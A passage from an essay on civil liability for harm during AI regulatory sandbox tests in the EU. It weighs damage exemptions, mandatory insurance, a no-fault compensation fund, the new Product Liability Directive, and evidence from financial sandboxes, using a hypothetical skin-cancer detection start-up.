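Under a full exemption, the patient in effect pays for part of the start-up's research. Fault-based liability is better for her in principle, but she would have to prove, for instance, that the start-up trained the software on too few pictures of skin like hers and that this caused it to miss the melanoma. If she has a one-in-four chance of proving it, her claim is worth €25,000 on average before legal costs, and she may never bring it.

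The FCA had already noted that waiving a rule can hamper claims that a firm breached it. Tran argues that waivers also weaken negligence claims, because courts often judge carelessness partly by whether a firm broke a regulatory duty, and the start-up can answer that it did what the regulator had agreed to. Tran adds that waiving penalties can also look like official acceptance of the firm's conduct.

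Tran's argument is strongest against sandboxes that suspend rules. The AI Act waives only fines, and Ahern reads its requirements as still applying during a test, so the patient could point to a breach. But the argument is a serious problem for the fault-based variant that Truby and his co-authors suggest, because the agreed test plan could become the developer's best defence.

Ahern suggests requiring sandbox participants to carry insurance that compensates third parties for harm from the experiment. That would help if the start-up owed the patient €100,000 and had only €20,000 in the bank. But an ordinary liability policy pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so if the law requires fault and the start-up took due care, the insurer owes nothing. To compensate the patient in that case, the policy would have to cover all harm from the test, whether or not the start-up was liable. Ahern's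 example, the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, comes close to this by making a self-driving car's insurer pay the victim first and then letting it reclaim the money from whoever was responsible.

Truby and his co-authors doubt that insurers will cover risks nobody can foresee. A sandbox should make such risks easier to insure, because the test plan limits how many people the product can harm. If 500 patients take part and the insurer guesses that there is a 5% chance of one €100,000 loss, the expected cost is €5,000. The guess could be badly wrong, but the insurer knows how many people are exposed and can cap its payouts.

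EU law already has a similar requirement in medicine. The Medical Device Regulation requires member states to ensure that insurance, a guarantee or an equivalent arrangement is in place for people harmed in a clinical investigation, the formal study of a device on patients. If the hospital's test counts as one, the patient should also have this protection inside an AI sandbox. The inventor of sandboxes modelled them on clinical trials, but a full exemption would leave out the compensation that trial participants can normally expect.

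### Tran's no-fault fund

Tran proposes that the state compensate the patient from a public fund. The patient would need to show that the software caused her loss, but not that it was defective or that anyone was at fault. Tran's model is vaccine injury compensation. In the United States, lawsuits over the combined diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus vaccine had driven all but one manufacturer out of the market by 1984. The government set up a no-fault programme two years later to keep vaccines available.

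Tran argues that the state should pay for harm because it designs and supervises the sandbox and so helps create the risk. This would spread the cost among taxpayers instead of leaving it with the victim. Tran shares Truby and colleagues' doubts about strict liability but rejects a wholesale exemption.

The fund would probably be affordable if it covered only sandbox tests. At the invented rate above, a dozen tests would cost it €60,000 on average. Causation is a harder problem. The American vaccine programme has a table of injuries and presumes that a vaccine caused them if they appear within a set time, but nobody could write such a table for a new AI system. Our patient would still have to show that the software's mistake delayed her diagnosis and that the delay cost her €100,000.

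A fund could also make developers less careful. Tran replies that the state can deter carelessness without making the developer pay all the compensation. That is true if the state reclaims money from careless developers, but deterring them with fines is harder if the sandbox waives fines. In a companion paper, *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (2025), Tran leaves open whether the fund would replace or supplement lawsuits.

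Neither the fund nor the full exemption has a clear precedent among the five sandboxes Tran compares. Firms remain liable in the EU, FCA and Saudi sandboxes. Brazil's guidance calls for compensation mechanisms but does not settle who pays.

In the fifth, Utah's AI learning laboratory, relief is more negotiable. Under a 2024 state law, officials can agree with a participant on lower fines, time to fix a violation before any penalty, and when the firm must pay restitution to users. But a business cannot escape Utah's consumer protection law by arguing that its AI made the misleading statement. The state accepts no liability for harm from a participant's tests, the opposite of what Tran proposes.

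### What EU liability law now covers

Under the AI Act, the patient's claim depends on whatever liability law applies. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove by making companies disclose evidence and shifting the burden of proof in some cases. The Commission abandoned the proposal in February 2025 after widespread criticism. Parliament's 2020 plan for strict operator liability did not become law either, so fault-based claims still depend mainly on national rules.

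The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI. The manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault, but the claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. A court can presume either point if technical complexity makes that point excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows it is likely.

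The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own, so a rejected job applicant or borrower can't claim under it. Truby and colleagues' plan would therefore need a new strict liability rule for hiring and credit-scoring tools once they are on the market, as well as an exemption before then.

It is less clear whether the directive covers the hospital's test. Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. "Putting into service" includes the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays for it. The AI Act does not treat supervised real-world testing as putting a system into service, but that rule applies only for the purposes of the Act.

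An older case suggests that courts might side with the patient. In *Veedfald* (2001), a defective fluid made for a Danish hospital service ruined a donor kidney before it could be transplanted. The fluid had never been on sale. The EU's Court of Justice still held that the maker had put it into circulation, the test under the 1985 directive, because the hospital had used it in treating a patient. A court could reason the same way about diagnostic software, although trying out experimental software differs from ordinary treatment.

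Truby and his co-authors argue that strict liability makes testing too risky. That argument is much weaker if the new directive does not apply to the test, because the start-up then faces mostly fault-based liability. If the directive does apply, their case is stronger, but the start-up could still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has excluded that defence.

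### Why firms might stay away

Ahern thinks the AI Act should have done more to protect sandbox participants from liability, and that its failure to do so may keep some firms away. There is little evidence that firms stay away for this reason. Tran, who shares the concern, concedes that existing liability rules "have not yet demonstrably impeded innovation". Spain's pilot offered no exemption from damages and still had almost four applicants for every place, though nobody knows how many firms decided not to apply.

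Ahern gives several other reasons for staying out of a sandbox. A developer may have to show its algorithms and trade secrets to officials who are also dealing with its competitors. Spain's rules promise permanent confidentiality, but the developer still has to trust the authority to keep that promise. It may also fear that officials will find a problem and stop the test.

Firms also have alternatives to a sandbox. A start-up with a simple question can ask the AI Office's service desk, and a large company can pay for legal advice and private testing. Ahern heard from advisers that well-resourced firms may think a sandbox would delay them and duplicate work they would have to do anyway. An exemption from damages would not protect firms' trade secrets or make the process faster.

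Liability can also give providers a reason to join a sandbox. Ahern notes that some worry about missing a risk that a court or regulator will later call foreseeable. Testing with officials gives them a chance to find such risks first. Under a full exemption, only liability for harm after market entry would still give them this reason to join.

### Whether a sandbox should certify a product

A presumption of conformity might attract more firms than an exemption from damages. Novelli and colleagues (2025), whom Ahern quotes, argue that the presumption would allow a simpler and faster conformity assessment based on the sandbox's exit documents. A notified body would not have to repeat tests that an authority had already supervised. For a small firm, this could save money on every product, whereas an exemption from damages helps only if something goes wrong.

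The objection is that customers would trust the product too much. Ruschemeier (2024) reports in *Thinking Outside the Box?* that Norway's data protection authority, which runs its own sandbox, asked the EU to state in the AI Act that taking part is not a "stamp of approval". Ruschemeier also warns that sandboxes must not give risky products of doubtful legality a free pass. Ahern mentions similar fears of "risk-washing" in finance, where firms might use a sandbox to make a product look safer than it is.

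A narrow presumption would partly answer this objection. If the authority had checked the mole software's accuracy on a representative set of photographs, the presumption could cover accuracy for those kinds of patients and nothing else. The authority would have to record exactly what it had tested, and a notified body could still look for rare faults. A narrow presumption would be more useful to the start-up than an exit report and less misleading than a general certificate. It would also put more pressure on the authority, which would have to answer for its judgement if the software failed.

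Buocz, Pfotenhauer and Eisenberger (2023), in *Regulatory sandboxes in the AI Act*, applied the 2021 draft to a case much like the one above, an AI system for detecting skin cancer that a developer wants to test in a member state. They saw considerable potential in the sandbox but found that it exposed innovators to liability, a concern they shared with Truby and his co-authors. They also criticised the draft for not requiring informed consent from the people in the test.

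As a remedy, Buocz and colleagues proposed a more specific legal basis modelled on clinical investigations of medical devices. The final Act requires consent for most real-world tests, which addresses one of their criticisms. But consent does not settle compensation, because a patient who agrees to let experimental software examine her moles has not necessarily agreed to bear a €100,000 loss if it fails.

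### Evidence from financial sandboxes

Truby and his co-authors support their case by crediting the FCA's financial sandbox with helping more than 700 firms and getting them to market 40% faster. The 700 figure is too high for the sandbox alone. The FCA had admitted 118 firms in five rounds by April 2019, and at that rate would have needed more than 20 further rounds to reach 700. The figure probably includes firms that received other help from the FCA's innovation programme.

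The 40% is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The FCA chose firms with well-developed test plans and gave each one a case officer. These firms might have been authorised faster than average without running a test, and the case officer's advice may have mattered more than the test.

The best evidence concerns fundraising. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, examined British financial technology firms from 2014 to mid-2019. Among 56 firms that entered the sandbox, they first compared those that had already entered with those that would enter later. The capital a firm raised rose by about 15%, or $700,000, over the two years after entry. They then matched 54 of the firms with 158 similar ones that never entered, and again found an increase of about 15%. A firm's probability of raising any capital rose by 50%.

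The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also reports better survival and more patents. The FCA picked firms it considered innovative, so entry was not random. Cornelli and colleagues found no difference in fundraising trends before entry, which makes the result more credible, but a firm may still have applied just as it was preparing to seek investors.

The sandbox seems to have helped partly by reducing legal uncertainty. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less guidance. This supports the claim that contact with a regulator helps small firms, even without an exemption from damages.

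Investors also appear to have treated admission as a mark of quality. The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry and no longer statistically significant after four. Since a test lasted six months, much of the benefit came before anyone could have seen the final results. Norway's regulator was worried that outsiders might read a place in a sandbox as approval in this way, whatever its legal status.

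A firm can attract more funding without making its product safer. An exemption from damages could even increase funding by moving costs from the firm to its victims. In the invented hospital test, the exemption would save the start-up an expected €5,000 and make it slightly more attractive to investors, while patients would face the same risk. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that it was too early to measure the effects on consumers or financial stability.

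Allen (2025), an American law professor, makes this gap in the evidence central to her criticism in *Regulatory Sandboxes*. She accepts that sandboxes benefit the firms inside them but sees little hard evidence that they have improved public welfare. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, did find positive effects beyond the participating firms, but a more active industry does not necessarily mean that fewer customers are injured or cheated.

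Allen also argues that sandboxes encourage countries to compete by relaxing their rules. A government that opens one signals to firms that can relocate that it is "open for business", and its neighbours may feel pressure to offer more. The single EU framework that Truby and his colleagues propose would limit this competition within the EU, because no member state could offer a better exemption than another, but it could do little about competition with countries outside.

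Her most worrying example comes from Canada, where provincial regulators let cryptocurrency trading platforms operate under special conditions in a sandbox. She cites research by Douglas Sarro, who found that the platforms still could not comply with the ordinary rules when the sandbox period ended. The regulators extended the relief rather than shut down businesses that already had customers. Truby and his co-authors rely on strict liability beginning at market entry, but a successful start-up with thousands of users could put the same pressure on legislators to postpone it.

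Allen's criticism applies less to the AI Act, which keeps developers liable and leaves its requirements in place. Her doubts about whether generative AI would prove useful also look less convincing now. Her point about regulators' incentives does not depend on those doubts. An official who has chosen a firm and spent months helping it may find it hard to declare the test a failure. Under Truby and his co-authors' scheme, that decision would also determine when victims could claim compensation under strict liability.

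Sandboxes are also expensive to run. In a 2019 UN-backed report that Allen cites, almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. The report concluded that regulators could resolve most questions without a live test, often more cheaply through an advice office. That may be less true of AI, because advice alone will not show how often the mole software misses a melanoma.

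According to The Regulatory Review, national authorities must send the AI Office annual reports on their sandboxes, including any incidents. These reports could provide the first systematic data on harm during AI tests. To find out whether sandboxes make products safer, researchers would also need to follow the products after launch and compare their injury and complaint rates with those of similar products that never went through a sandbox.
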